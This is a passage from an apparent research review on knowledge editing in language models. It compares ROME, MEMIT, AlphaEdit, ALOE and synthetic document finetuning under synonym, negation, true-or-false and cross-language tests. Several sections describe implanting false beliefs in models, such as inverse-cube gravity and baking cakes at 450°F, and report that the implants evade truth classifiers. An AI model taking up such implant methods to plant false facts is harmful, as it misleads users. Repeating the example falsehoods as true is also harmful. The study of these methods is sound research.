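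But the wordings in this experiment change only the relation, and ROME's edits nearly always survive that. So the failures of edits to knowledge neurons can't tell us by themselves that the model has no common route to the fact. (ROME's success doesn't prove that there is a single record either, since ROME tends to tie the new object to the name whatever the relation.)

Chen and colleagues also got better results by changing how they chose which neurons to edit. They scored each neuron by its average importance across the wordings of a fact, minus a penalty for variation, and edited the highest-scoring ones. For inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8B, this raised the score on other wordings from 0.08 to 0.29, the same as on the edited wording. The model's perplexity rose by 14%, compared with 93% when they changed every neuron found under any wording. Some neurons therefore seem to matter for many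 wordings, as one would expect if the copies overlap. However, the selection seems to have used the same wordings as the test, so the result doesn't show that an edit would carry over to wordings that weren't used to choose the neurons.

Chen and colleagues also propose that attention selects which neurons a given prompt uses. When they weakened the strongest attention scores for a prompt, that prompt's knowledge neurons became much less active, while those found under other wordings changed little. If so, the low overlap may partly reflect how different prompts reach a fact, which the search can't separate from the fact itself.

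### Facts learned from many wordings

An edit usually teaches a fact through a single prompt, whereas most well-known facts appear in many different sentences in a model's training data. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed how much this matters with models trained from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography has six sentences, covering the person's birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work, and each sentence has about 50 possible templates. They trained a small GPT-2-style model on the biographies, fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, and tested it on questions about the other half.

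With one biography per person, the model could reproduce the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. With five biographies per person, each with different wording and sentence order, it answered 96.6% correctly. When the five biographies differed in wording but kept the same sentence order, it answered 41% correctly.

To find out why, they trained simple classifiers to predict a person's details from the model's vectors. In the model trained on one biography per person, a classifier predicted the employer with only 2% accuracy until the token just before the employer's name. In the model trained on five varied biographies per person, accuracy was close to 100% before any of the six details had appeared. The first model had tied the employer to the whole preceding passage, including the birth date and the university, while the second had tied it to the person's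 name.

So ordinary training can also tie a fact to one wording, if the training text only ever states it that way. This counts against the claim that the failures are no evidence of how models store facts. But it also suggests that a narrow edit may be the normal result of learning from so little text. If so, the edit would be a poor guide to how the model stores facts it learned from thousands of varied sentences.

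Another experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li suggests that varied training does more than add a separate association for each wording. They added a second group of 100,000 people with five varied biographies each, left the first group with one each, and fine-tuned only on questions about the second group. Accuracy on questions about the first group rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. The training data gave the first group's details in only one wording, so the model can't have learned a separate association for each wording. It apparently learned from the second group to attach details to names, and did the same for the first. Adding ordinary text from Wikipedia and books instead of the second group did not have this effect.

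*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reuses these biographies and cites earlier work as showing that small models trained on them store and use knowledge much as large models do. Its results show that facts can become independent of how a sentence expresses the relation. The test questions always give the person's full name, so the results don't show whether facts also become independent of the name.

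### Synthetic documents compared with weight edits

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) applied varied training to a large existing model, Llama 3.3 70B, and compared this training with weight edits and prompting. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time. Some were plausible, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a move to LIV Golf in 2022, and others were absurd, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. For each fact, they had a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true.

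The training method was synthetic document finetuning. A language model wrote 40,000 documents consistent with the description, including news articles, academic papers and textbook passages, each about 500 tokens long. Slocum and colleagues then trained Llama on these and 40,000 ordinary web texts. For the weight edits, they split the description into single-sentence claims and applied AlphaEdit to each. For prompting, they had a language model write 20 persuasive system prompts and used the one that worked best.

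The tests required the model to apply the false facts as well as restate them. For the false fact that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the tasks included writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment. Training and prompting both led the model to act on most of the false facts in such tasks, and the absurd ones were the main exception. AlphaEdit mostly failed to produce this effect. When another model argued against the fact over four turns, or when the prompt warned that the model had just learned something false, the prompted models often abandoned the fact, while the trained models usually kept to it.

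After implanting 20 false facts and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B, they also trained classifiers to separate true statements from false ones using the model's vectors, and tested each classifier on a topic it hadn't seen. The classifiers detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. An implanted fact can therefore look like one the model learned in the ordinary way, at least to this kind of classifier.

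The same model could thus learn a fact far more thoroughly than AlphaEdit's results suggest, as one would expect if the editing method were at fault. The comparison is rather uneven, though, because the documents contain about 20 million tokens per fact, while the edits were a set of single sentences. Many of the claims are also poorly suited to AlphaEdit, which needs a compact subject and object. A claim about the margin by which Kansas voters passed an amendment in 2022, for example, has neither. Giving AlphaEdit more rewordings of each claim did not consistently improve its results.

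The small size of a typical edit doesn't seem to be the problem. Slocum and colleagues also trained with rank-one updates, the same mathematical form as ROME's. One pass through the documents gave weak results, but ten passes produced strong belief in the false fact. (Training of this kind normally updates many matrices, while ROME updates one.)

### Could the success come from many separate associations?

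Forty thousand documents could create enough separate associations to cover nearly any direct question about the fact. Slocum and colleagues have some evidence on this from an experiment that kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how much they differed from one another. A model trained only on paraphrases of the description did about as well on direct questions as one trained on varied documents, but much worse on the indirect tasks.

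So success on direct questions is weak evidence that the model has learned anything more general than a list of associations. Success on the indirect tasks is better evidence, but not conclusive. The descriptions include some consequences of the false fact, and varied documents probably state more of them, so the model might have learned those consequences separately too. This explanation is less plausible for more remote consequences. For example, a model trained on the false law of gravity also changed its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

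The old fact can survive this kind of training. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but when asked to find the errors in a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false. A version of Qwen3-32B trained on the cake fact noted in its reasoning that 350°F is common advice, then settled on 450°F. So even a successful implant may be an override of the old fact, like ROME's but triggered by many more prompts.

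None of these experiments deliberately withholds a synonym. One could first check that a model treats "toothache" and "odontalgia" as equivalent, then train it on thousands of documents about toothache that never contain the word "odontalgia", and then ask it about odontalgia. If the model stored separate associations for each word, this training would not add any for "odontalgia", so a correct answer would be strong evidence that the two words share a record.

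Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, withheld whole facts from training instead. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, stating each document's fact in a tag at the start of the prompt. They then put a new false fact in the tag and asked questions about it. The original model followed the new fact without mentioning the tag in 9% of answers, compared with 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

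The model had read no documents about the new facts, so associations learned from such documents can't explain the result. As in the experiment with the second group of biographies, training on some facts changed how the model handled others. But each new fact was in the prompt, so this is a form of in-context editing and provides little evidence about how weights store facts. The starting figure of 0.09 is also misleading on its own, because when the original model accepted a fact, it nearly always cited the prompt as the source, and Sutradhar and Roger count such answers as failures.

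### Selecting edits by meaning

If the fault lies in the method, a method that recognises different wordings of the same question should do better. *ALOE* (Li, Xu and Xu, 2026) divides an edit into an address, which determines when the edit takes effect, and a write, which supplies the new answer. ROME in effect has an address too, since the key and the covariance determine how much of the edit each prompt receives, but ROME doesn't train it to respond to other wordings. ALOE learns its addresses from examples, including rewordings that should trigger the edit and questions about the same subject that should not.

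In the edited layer, ALOE adds a term for each edit $i$ to the usual output:

$$Wh + \sum_i g_i(h)\,u_i, \qquad g_i(h) = \phi\big(\alpha_i (v_i^\top \bar h - \tau_i)\big).$$

Here $h$ is the vector that enters the matrix, and $\bar h$ is $h$ scaled to length one. The address is $v_i$ and the write is $u_i$. The function $\phi$ turns the match between $v_i$ and $\bar h$ into a gate value between 0 (shut) and 1 (open), where $\tau_i$ sets the threshold and $\alpha_i$ sets the steepness. ALOE leaves the original matrix $W$ unchanged, so its edits are overrides by design.

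Li and colleagues tested ALOE on three benchmarks and three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, inserting between 839 and 1,301 facts at once. Efficacy was between 95.5% and 99.9%, and locality between 98.1% and 100%, but the edits worked only 21.7% to 47.2% of the time on reworded prompts. AlphaEdit reached 90.1% on the reworded zsRE questions in Llama-3.1-8B, but its locality score was only 52.7%.

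In a sample of 256 CounterFact edits to Llama-3.1-8B, the average gate value was 0.860 for the edit prompts and 0.057 for the rewordings, so most rewordings never triggered the edit. Because the failure happened at the gate and the edit left the stored facts unchanged, the scores are not evidence that Llama stores each fact separately for each wording.

Another of the paper's results suggests that the model's vectors contain enough information to match different wordings of a question, even though their plain similarity doesn't reveal it. Before building the gates, Li and colleagues tested their learned comparison on subjects left out of its training. It recognised 99.1% of rewordings, while comparing the raw vectors recognised 18.0%. The finished gates lost much of this ability. ALOE sets their thresholds to keep unrelated prompts out, and Li and colleagues say the gates rarely open for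 rewordings far from those used in training.

CounterFact's rewordings keep the subject's name, so these failures occur on what is normally the easiest kind of rewording. ALOE builds each address from the whole request, including the relation, which may be why it has trouble with changes in wording that barely affect ROME. Using the whole request also lets ALOE separate different questions about the same subject, which ROME does poorly. It is unclear how ALOE would handle a synonym for the subject.

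### What a single edit leaves open

Ye and colleagues argue that researchers shouldn't expect one edit to determine how a model answers prompts outside the edit. Suppose the edit data consist of texts $x$ with probabilities $p(x)$. A common measure of how far the edited model $P_\theta$ is from fitting them is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, P_\theta) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{P_\theta(x)}.$$

A text with $p(x) = 0$ contributes nothing to this sum. If the edit data contain "toothache" but never "tooth pain", a model that now outputs "lawyer" for both can fit the data as well as one that outputs "lawyer" for "toothache" and "dentist" for "tooth pain". Which of these models the edit produces depends on inductive biases, meaning everything besides the edit data that steers the edit towards one solution, such as the layer, the learning rate and the model's weights before the edit.

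Their example of the learning rate shows how arbitrary some of these biases are. ROME, MEMIT and many later methods search for the new value vector with a learning rate of 0.5, which produces vectors of abnormal length. Lowering the rate to 0.01 brought the lengths back into the model's normal range, and the edits still worked. MEMIT with this one change outperformed MEMIT-LTI, which adds three sets of constraints to stop edits from spreading to other questions about the subject. The facts stored in the original model were the same throughout, so the difference came from the method.

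Ye and colleagues don't report the effect on aliases. It could well be negative, because an unusually long value vector helps an edit carry over to a synonym that receives only a small share of that vector. If so, the same model would appear to store facts more narrowly or more broadly depending on the learning rate.

A weakness of the argument about undetermined prompts is that it applies to all training. Ordinary training text also leaves most possible prompts undetermined, yet models answer many of them sensibly because of their inductive biases, which include the way a model already represents "toothache" and "tooth pain". A failure on a synonym is therefore still some evidence about the model, but it's hard to interpret without knowing how much the editing method contributed. Testing several methods on the same pairs of names would help.

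Damage to the model complicates this further. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, found that weight edits consistently harmed models' core abilities, and that a simple system which looks up the new fact and supplies it to the model did better in every condition they tested. They trace the harm to directions in which the model's vectors normally vary very little. If an edit shifts a layer's output by $c_k$ along direction $k$, they measure the relative change as

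$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k},$$

where $n$ is the number of sample inputs and $\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}$ is the typical size of the output in that direction. In one late layer of Llama-3.1-8B, $\sigma_k$ is about 100 million times larger in the strongest direction than in the weakest, so a shift that is negligible in one can be enormous in the other. A large relative change needn't matter if the model makes no use of the direction, as Ren and colleagues accept. But after hundreds of edits, a wrong answer under a synonym may be a sign of general damage and have little to do with either name.

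Ye and colleagues propose relying on the model's own ability to combine facts. They asked chat-style questions that combined an edited fact with a second one, and another language model rated how well each answer agreed with the edit. After ROME's edits, Qwen3.5-9B scored 65.8 out of 100, up from 6.4 before editing, and the less capable Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.0. Of Qwen's answers, 56.7% got full marks and 24.2% got none, which suggests that the model tended either to use the new fact properly or not to use it at all.

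A model could handle a synonym in the same way, by first writing that odontalgia is toothache. A right answer reached this way would be weak evidence about how the fact is stored, because the model would have replaced one name with the other before looking up the fact. It could do this just as well whether it stores the fact once or separately for each name.

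## Edited models under negation and true-or-false questions

A synonym test rewords a prompt without changing its meaning, whereas adding "not" reverses the meaning while keeping nearly all the words. For example, an edit might change the native language of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. A model that has only learned to produce "English" after her name will probably also complete "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English", which a model that has learned the edit as a fact should not do.

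True-or-false questions are also useful, because they test the edited fact with an answer that the edit never targeted. When the model judges the statement "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English", the right answer is now "true" instead of "English".

### Four pairings of edit and query

In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), who are not the team that developed RoSE, tested edited models with both negation and true-or-false questions. They edited Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with nine locate-then-edit methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, on four datasets. For each dataset, they made 2,000 edits in successive batches of 100.

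In the negation test, they wrote each edit and each query in a positive and a negated form and tried all four pairings. A negated edit trains the model to continue "is not" with "English". They then counted how often the model produced exactly the new object. These are the results for MEMIT in Llama-3-8B:

| Dataset | Edit "is", query "is" | Edit "is", query "is not" | Edit "is not", query "is not" | Edit "is not", query "is" |
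|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 97.8% | 81.5% |
| zsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 94.8% | 83.5% |
| MQuAKE (made for multi-step questions) | 96.7% | 60.0% | 95.6% | 79.0% |
| WikiData-CounterFact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 73.7% | 43.6% |

If edits worked like statements, scores would be low wherever the edit and the query disagree. But on CounterFact, all nine methods scored between 66.9% and 76.7% on negated queries after ordinary edits. Liu and colleagues conclude that every method collapses on every dataset, and that the words between the subject and the object contribute very little.

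One would expect high scores, because "not" comes after "Darrieux" in these sentences and so leaves the key unchanged. Only the later layers can account for "not", and they evidently do to some extent, because adding it lowered MEMIT's score on CounterFact by 29 points, a larger drop than "very little" suggests.

The WikiData-CounterFact results fit the claim of total collapse even less well. In Llama-3-8B, the nine methods produced the new object for only 4% to 8% of negated queries, compared with 65% to 78% of positive ones. (Liu and colleagues write that the scores for mismatched pairs are usually higher on this dataset than on the others, but their table shows the reverse.)

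However, the low scores may not mean that the edited models handled the negation correctly. The dataset has prompts such as "The name of the child of Kanye West is", and when "not" is added, a model could easily continue with "known". By the looser rule, which requires only that the new object be more probable than the old one, the same models scored 76% to 81% on the negated queries. So the new object was usually still more probable than the old one, but some other word was the most probable.

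### What unedited models do with "not"

Liu and colleagues don't report how the models answered the negated queries before editing, which makes the scores hard to interpret. Before the edit, "English" is a correct and natural way to finish "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not", so the unedited model may already give some of the answers that count as failures. The looser rule makes this problem worse, because an unedited model that handled negation perfectly would always prefer "English" to "French" here.

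Models also handle negation badly with facts they learned in training. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight unedited models pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model got the first question right, it gave the same answer to the second between 37% and 71% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5, one of the recent commercial models tested, repeated its answer in about 40% of cases.

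The worst was Llama 3.1-8B, a close relative of the model that Liu and colleagues edited, at 71.1%. For a rough comparison, we can divide MEMIT's score on negated CounterFact queries by its score on positive ones:

$$\frac{69.4}{98.2} \approx 71\%.$$

The close match is partly coincidental, because one experiment used questions and the other used sentences to complete, and the rates vary widely between datasets. Llama 3.1-8B repeated its answer for 57% of PopQA questions, which cover facts of varying popularity, and for 87% of RippleEdits questions. For MEMIT's edits, the rates were 62% on MQuAKE, 91% on zsRE and 8% on WikiData-CounterFact. Still, the results don't clearly show that models repeat edited facts under negation much more often than learned ones.

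We might expect edited models to repeat their new answers more often than learned ones, because they give the new answers a much higher probability, and Yoon and colleagues found that models repeat an answer more often when they are more confident in it. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) reports the same difference in probability for AlphaEdit and EMMET, a related method. A fair baseline would therefore use learned facts that the model holds with similar confidence.

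Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, help explain why unedited models fail on negated prompts. They compared the probabilities of two answers to prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Llama-3.1-8B gave the right answer the higher probability for 95.2% of positive prompts but only 50.5% of negated ones, which is about chance. In 97.4% of pairs, though, adding the negation shifted the relative probabilities in the right direction. Attention in the later layers caused some of the errors by promoting words associated with "amphibian" whether or not the prompt negated it. When Zhou and colleagues stopped the later attention layers from drawing information from most of the prompt, accuracy on negated prompts rose to as much as 67.8%.

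In edited models, "not" similarly weakens the new answer but often fails to overturn it, so the negation test is weak evidence that edited facts differ from learned ones. But learned facts may also behave partly like associations when a prompt negates them, so the similarity doesn't show that edits change propositions.

### True-or-false questions

In Qwen2.5-7B, MEMIT's edits to CounterFact facts succeeded on 93.4% of direct queries but only 37.3% of true-or-false questions. The drop was smaller in Llama-3-8B, from 98.2% to 64.6%, and AlphaEdit's edits to that model succeeded on 76.5% of true-or-false questions. Liu and colleagues assume that the two tasks are about equally difficult, so they take the gap as further evidence that edits rely on shortcuts.

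Here the scoring partly makes up for the lack of a baseline. Liu and colleagues left out statements that the model answered "true" to both before and after editing, so an unedited model would score zero. They kept statements that went from true to false and counted them as failures, which makes the scores slightly too low. A score of 64.6% means that the model changed its answer to "true" on most of the statements counted. An edit that only made "English" more likely after "Darrieux" would not obviously cause that change.

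Two other explanations would make this result less impressive. The edit may make the statement easier for the model to predict, and the model may tend to call predictable statements true. Or the edit may have made the model more likely to call any statement true. After editing with EMMET on MQuAKE, Qwen2.5-7B gave the new answer to 38.2% of direct queries but called 74.1% of the statements true, which suggests that this can happen. One could check by asking the edited model about a third language, such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is Spanish", and about people whose facts nobody edited.

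The prompt's instructions may also explain the low scores. In the true-or-false test, the model is instructed to act as a strict fact-checker and answer in one word. In the RoSE experiments, edits that worked in a plain sentence often failed in a question with instructions, even though the right answer was still the new object. To isolate the effect of the instructions, one would have to ask the direct question with the same instructions.

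Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) used better controls in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* They applied seven editing methods to about 2,000 real errors in each of three models, and scored the models before and after. Their test includes yes-or-no questions where the correct answer is "yes" and others where it is "no", so a model that always says "yes" gains nothing overall. It also includes rephrased, multiple-choice and reversed questions. Every method except in-context editing raised scores on these questions only slightly or lowered them. GRACE, which stores edits in a separate table instead of the weights, was among the best methods on the direct question but lowered the model's scores on every other kind. The gap that Liu and colleagues report is therefore probably real, though its exact size is uncertain.

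### Two thousand edits in one model

Liu and colleagues report results only for models with 2,000 edits, so some of the failures could reflect accumulated damage from the many edits. Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *KnowledgeSmith*, applied between 1 and 10,000 edits with AlphaEdit and tested 13 models on multiple-choice questions. They found that more edits could trigger what they call consistency collapse, in which edited facts contradict the model's other knowledge.

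However, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, varied the number of facts that MEMIT edits at once and found only marginal differences from single edits. Their tests are relevant to negation because they measure how often the new answer appears where it doesn't belong. But Zhang, Ye and colleagues inserted all the facts in each batch at once, while Liu and colleagues applied twenty batches in sequence, which gives damage more chance to build up.

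Batch editing therefore seems unlikely to be the main cause of the negation results, especially in Llama-3-8B, where the direct queries still worked. It could matter more for true-or-false questions, which also require the model to follow instructions and judge whether a statement is true. Repeating both tests with one edit at a time would settle how much batch editing matters.

### When the new answer appears too often

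The failures under negation are one case of a wider problem, which Zhang and colleagues call editing overfit. After an edit that makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft, a model may answer "Steve Jobs" when asked which university the founder of Microsoft attended. The table shows the average probability that GPT-J assigned to the new object when it was the wrong answer.

| Question | Unedited | ROME | MEMIT | Fine-tuning |
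|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second step from the edited fact | 0.27% | 41.03% | 25.80% | 42.51% |
| Same subject, different relation | 0.63% | 54.15% | 33.45% | 37.5% |
| Different subject, same relation | 0.31% | 2.51% | 0.95% | 56.46% |

As in the experiments by Ye and colleagues, ROME and MEMIT tie the new object to the subject, while fine-tuning ties it to the relation as well. Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to the training objective, which trains the model to produce the new object after one prompt and includes few examples of when not to produce it. When they added paraphrases of the edited fact to MEMIT's training, the overfitting got worse, but adding other facts about the same subject reduced it.

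This also happens with methods other than locate-then-edit. When Slocum and colleagues trained models on synthetic documents, the implanted fact appeared in the models' answers to unrelated questions, unless the training data also included ordinary web text and each synthetic document began with a tag.

The edits also improved results on the two-step questions, where the probability of the right answer rose from 5.2% to 18.0% with ROME. One edit changes the origin of the musician Spike Hughes from London to Philadelphia, and the model then has to name a food associated with the city he comes from. However, "cheesesteaks" may become more likely only because it is associated with the word "Philadelphia", as with "physician" in the Pierre Curie example.

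### Whether editing resembles an adversarial attack

Liu and colleagues explain the failures by comparing edits with adversarial attacks. An attacker can make an image classifier label a panda as a gibbon by adding faint noise to the picture. The noise looks nothing like a gibbon, but it exploits a shortcut in the network. Editing also steers the output towards a target with as small a change as possible, but it changes the weights instead of the input. Nothing in this objective requires the change to reflect meaning, so Liu and colleagues expect edits to exploit shortcuts too.

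The argument shows that shortcuts are possible, but it would also apply to ordinary training, which rewards a model for predicting the next token and not for getting the meaning right. Unedited models fail at negation in much the same way, so the negation results don't have to come from a shortcut specific to editing. And a shortcut that produced the word "English" without regard to meaning would not explain why edited models often change their answers to true-or-false questions.

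Zhang and colleagues' LTI constraints allow a more direct test of whether unnatural shortcuts cause the negation failures. The constraints push the edited model's internal vectors and predictions towards those of an unedited model that has just read the new fact in its prompt, so they should reduce the failures if shortcuts are the cause. With ROME in GPT-J, they lowered the new object's probability on two-step questions from 41.0% to 11.1% and barely changed the right answer's probability. But in Liu and colleagues' tests on negated CounterFact queries in Llama-3-8B, MEMIT-LTI scored 66.9%, compared with 69.4% for plain MEMIT. Although the constraints may be too weak to remove every shortcut, this result counts somewhat against the comparison with attacks.

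### When the old answer returns

An edited model can also give the new answer to a plain prompt but return to the old one when certain text comes first. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call such an edit superficial. They tried three kinds of text: a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated, and a question containing the old answer, such as "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" With the Wikipedia summary, Llama-3-8B returned to the old answer in 52.75% of cases after MEMIT's edits and 72.53% after AlphaEdit's.

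Xie and colleagues built their test set from facts on which a ROME-edited model had already gone back to the old answer, so these percentages describe facts known to be vulnerable, not edits in general.

Xie and colleagues propose a mechanism with two parts. In the early layers, the added text weakens the new answer at the last token of the subject's name, though the new answer still ranks above the old one there. In later layers, certain attention heads carry the old answer to the end of the prompt, where it overtakes the new one. When the researchers switched off the most influential of these heads in models edited with ROME, the average probability of the old answer fell from 57% to 36%, but that of the new answer rose only from 16% to 21%.

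The first part agrees with the formula for an edit's share, which may explain how edits can be both too strong and too weak. Words after the name, such as "is not", don't change the key, so the new answer persists even where it is wrong, but words before the name can change the key and weaken the edit. A prompt such as "It is false that the mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" puts the negation before the name, so it might produce "English" less often.

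The second part is harder to interpret because all three kinds of text mention the old answer, so the attention heads could be copying it from the prompt. Xie and colleagues believe that the heads contain the original knowledge, which would mean that the old fact survives the edit. But text in the prompt can influence unedited models too. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, unedited Llama-2-7B gave a wrong answer a probability of 1.2% on questions about other subjects, and 16.4% when a sentence containing that answer came first. One control would be to add text about a third answer, such as German in the Darrieux example. If the edited model switched to German as readily as to French, the return of "French" would be no evidence that the old fact survives.

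A test is less biased when the challenge doesn't name the old answer. Huang and colleagues challenged edited models over ten turns, for instance by telling them their answer was wrong. In Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, scores for facts edited with ROME and MEMIT barely changed, but in Llama-2-7B scores fell sharply for every method. In-context edits had done better than ROME and MEMIT on the direct question but were much less robust when challenged.

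## Edits tested in other languages and other tokenisations

Translation is the hardest kind of synonym test, because the new wording may share no tokens with the old one. A shared word might explain why an edit to "Prince" also holds for "Prince Roger Nelson", but not why an English edit also holds in Hindi, which uses a different script. GPT-2 was too weak in French for the "fromage" result to show much, but newer models are much better at many languages.

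An English synonym changes only the subject of the question, whereas a translation also changes the rest of the question and the expected answer. Success is therefore more informative than failure. If an edit carries over to a language in another script, and the model's other answers in that language stay the same, the edit can't be only an association between particular tokens. A failure could mean that the model stores the fact separately for each language, that it never learned the fact in the second language, or that it gave the right answer in the wrong language. As with English synonyms, the edit may also have added an override for one name and left a single, language-neutral record unchanged.

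### English edits and Chinese questions

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, used GPT-4 to translate 1,037 zsRE test items into Chinese, and human translators corrected about 6% of the items. They edited models in English, then asked a reworded question in each language. The table shows how often Chinese-LLaMA-Plus-7B, a LLaMA model with extra Chinese training, gave exactly the right answer. The last column shows the share of answers to unrelated Chinese questions that stayed exactly the same after the edit.

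| Method | Edit prompt | Reworded in English | Reworded in Chinese | Unrelated Chinese answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 97.2% | 87.9% | 6.8% | 67.6% |
| MEMIT | 92.5% | 82.0% | 6.8% | 91.5% |
| IKE (in-context) | 99.9% | 98.4% | 69.7% | 6.8% |

IKE's result suggests that the model can usually match a Chinese question to an English fact when both are in its prompt. So when ROME and MEMIT fail, it's probably not because the model is completely unable to connect the names. But IKE also changed most of the unrelated answers, and some of its successes may come from the model repeating the new answer whatever the question.

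Wang and colleagues also give partial credit for answers that overlap with the right one. ROME scores 26.7% in Chinese by that measure, but this is weak evidence of even modest transfer, because plain fine-tuning scored 22.1% in Chinese despite producing the exact answer less than 1% of the time in either language.

*CLM-Bench* (Hu, Zhou and Xiao, 2026), a newer benchmark, has the same problem. Its cross-language scores are probably about what the unedited model would get, which would mean almost no transfer. It contains 1,010 edits about Chinese history, literature and other subjects, because translated English datasets include many names that are obscure in Chinese. After 1,000 English edits with MEMIT, Llama3-8B scored 75.5% in English and 44.4% in Chinese. But PMET, a related method, scored 43.2% in Chinese after the same edits, even though they had hardly worked in English (19.6%). In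 the other direction, Chinese edits also gave nearly the same English score with both methods (19.6% with MEMIT and 19.5% with PMET).

Hu and colleagues also found that a model can hold different edited answers to the same question in Chinese and English. When they edited facts in both languages at once, each language scored about as well as when they edited it alone, and the changes to the model's internal vectors were additive. They conclude that models store multilingual knowledge in separate subspaces. *MLaKE*, a benchmark of multilingual edits, similarly attributes poor transfer to models using different parameters for different languages.

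These results don't show that the model learned the original fact separately in each language. Even if it had learned the fact only once, two overrides with different triggers would add up in the same way and could give different answers in the two languages.

### Related languages and shared scripts

In *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest test of transfer between languages. They chose 500 facts that a model knew in one language, edited each to a false answer, and asked about it in 13 languages. They tested several models with 7 billion weights, using ROME, MEMIT and fine-tuning. The three methods gave similar patterns (a correlation of 0.87).

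Edits carried over best between languages with the same script. The highest average transfer rate was 37.6% for pairs of languages that share a script (in Mistral) and 8.4% for pairs that don't (in the multilingual model BLOOM). Agreement between a model's answers in different languages before editing poorly predicted whether edits would carry over. Most models' answers agreed more between Cyrillic and Latin-script languages than among the Cyrillic languages, but edits carried over better among the Cyrillic ones.

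One weakness is that the test required the model to know each fact only in the language of the edit. Four of the models answered an average of 27.6% of all questions correctly in their best language but 11.8% across all 13 languages. Many of the failures may therefore involve facts that the model could never state in the second language, and those failures don't show whether it stores known facts once or several times.

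Still, some edits did carry over between scripts. In BLOOM, 28% of successful Italian edits also produced the false answer in Hindi. The same name has no letters in common in Italian and Hindi, and an edit counted as carrying over only if the model wrote the false answer in Hindi, which is unlikely to happen by chance. This is some of the best evidence against the strict association view, but it comes from only one language pair in one model, and Ifergan and colleagues picked out that pair as notable.

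Languages that share a script are often related, as French, Italian and Spanish are, so it is hard to tell which matters more. Hindi and Urdu help separate the two because their speakers can largely understand each other in everyday speech but use different scripts, Devanagari for Hindi and a form of the Arabic script for Urdu. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, edited models in five languages and measured how far each edit shifted the log-odds of the new answer over the old one. With ROME in Llama-3.1-8B, Hindi edits to CounterFact facts moved the log-odds by 0.73 in Hindi but only 0.07 in Urdu. German edits moved them by 1.30 in German and 0.88 in English.

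With AlphaEdit, Hindi edits moved the Urdu log-odds by 0.71, nearly as much as the Hindi log-odds (0.82). Chinese edits also moved the Urdu log-odds by 0.71, so this shift probably has nothing to do with how close Hindi and Urdu are.

Ifergan and colleagues found relatively high transfer between Hindi and Bengali in BLOOM and Mistral. They count this as transfer within the Devanagari script, but Bengali has its own script, so this is better seen as transfer between related languages that are written differently. A shared script therefore helps a great deal, but edits can transfer without one.

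Recognising names may be a large part of the difficulty. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (2026) found that unedited models were 13% less accurate when the question and the source of the knowledge used different scripts. Starting the model's reasoning with the name in its original language helped more on those questions than on others. If a model often fails to recognise a name in another script, we should expect edits often not to carry over to that script, even when the model stores each fact only once.

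### Names with the same spelling

Many names have the same spelling in several languages, so even the results for languages that share a script don't show whether edits follow meaning. A prompt that begins with "Bach" or "Jeff Bezos" gives ROME the same key in English, French and Italian.

A better test would compare names spelled the same in two languages, such as "Bach", with names spelled differently, such as "Florence" and "Firenze", within one pair of languages. If the model recognised both kinds of name before the edit, and edits carried over about equally well to both, shared tokens could not explain the transfer. If edits reached "Bach" but not "Firenze", the apparent transfer between languages would mostly be transfer between identical strings. Ifergan and colleagues report results by language pair and don't separate the two kinds of name. Their dataset lists each subject's name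 in every language where Wikidata has one, so an experimenter could sort the existing questions by spelling.

Prompts that mix languages would isolate the subject even better. For example, a prompt could use the Hindi name in an otherwise English sentence and call for an English answer. If the edit worked there but failed on a question entirely in Hindi, the obstacle would have to be the relation or the answer, not the name.

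*Aligning Language Models with Real-time Knowledge Editing* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests aliases in CRAFT, a Chinese benchmark that draws on recent economic statistics and company accounts. The alias questions replace an indicator's name with a specialist synonym from a hand-compiled list. The facts are so recent that the models could answer almost none of them before editing (under 1% for Llama-3.1-8B). This suits a test of whether an edit adds new information, but the experimenter can't first check that the model gives the same answer under both names.

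Tang and colleagues also propose an editing method, KEDAS, that stores each new fact in several forms, including one with aliases. For example, it also stores a fact about Microsoft's assets under "MSFT". A correct answer to a question about MSFT therefore doesn't show that the model itself linked the two names.

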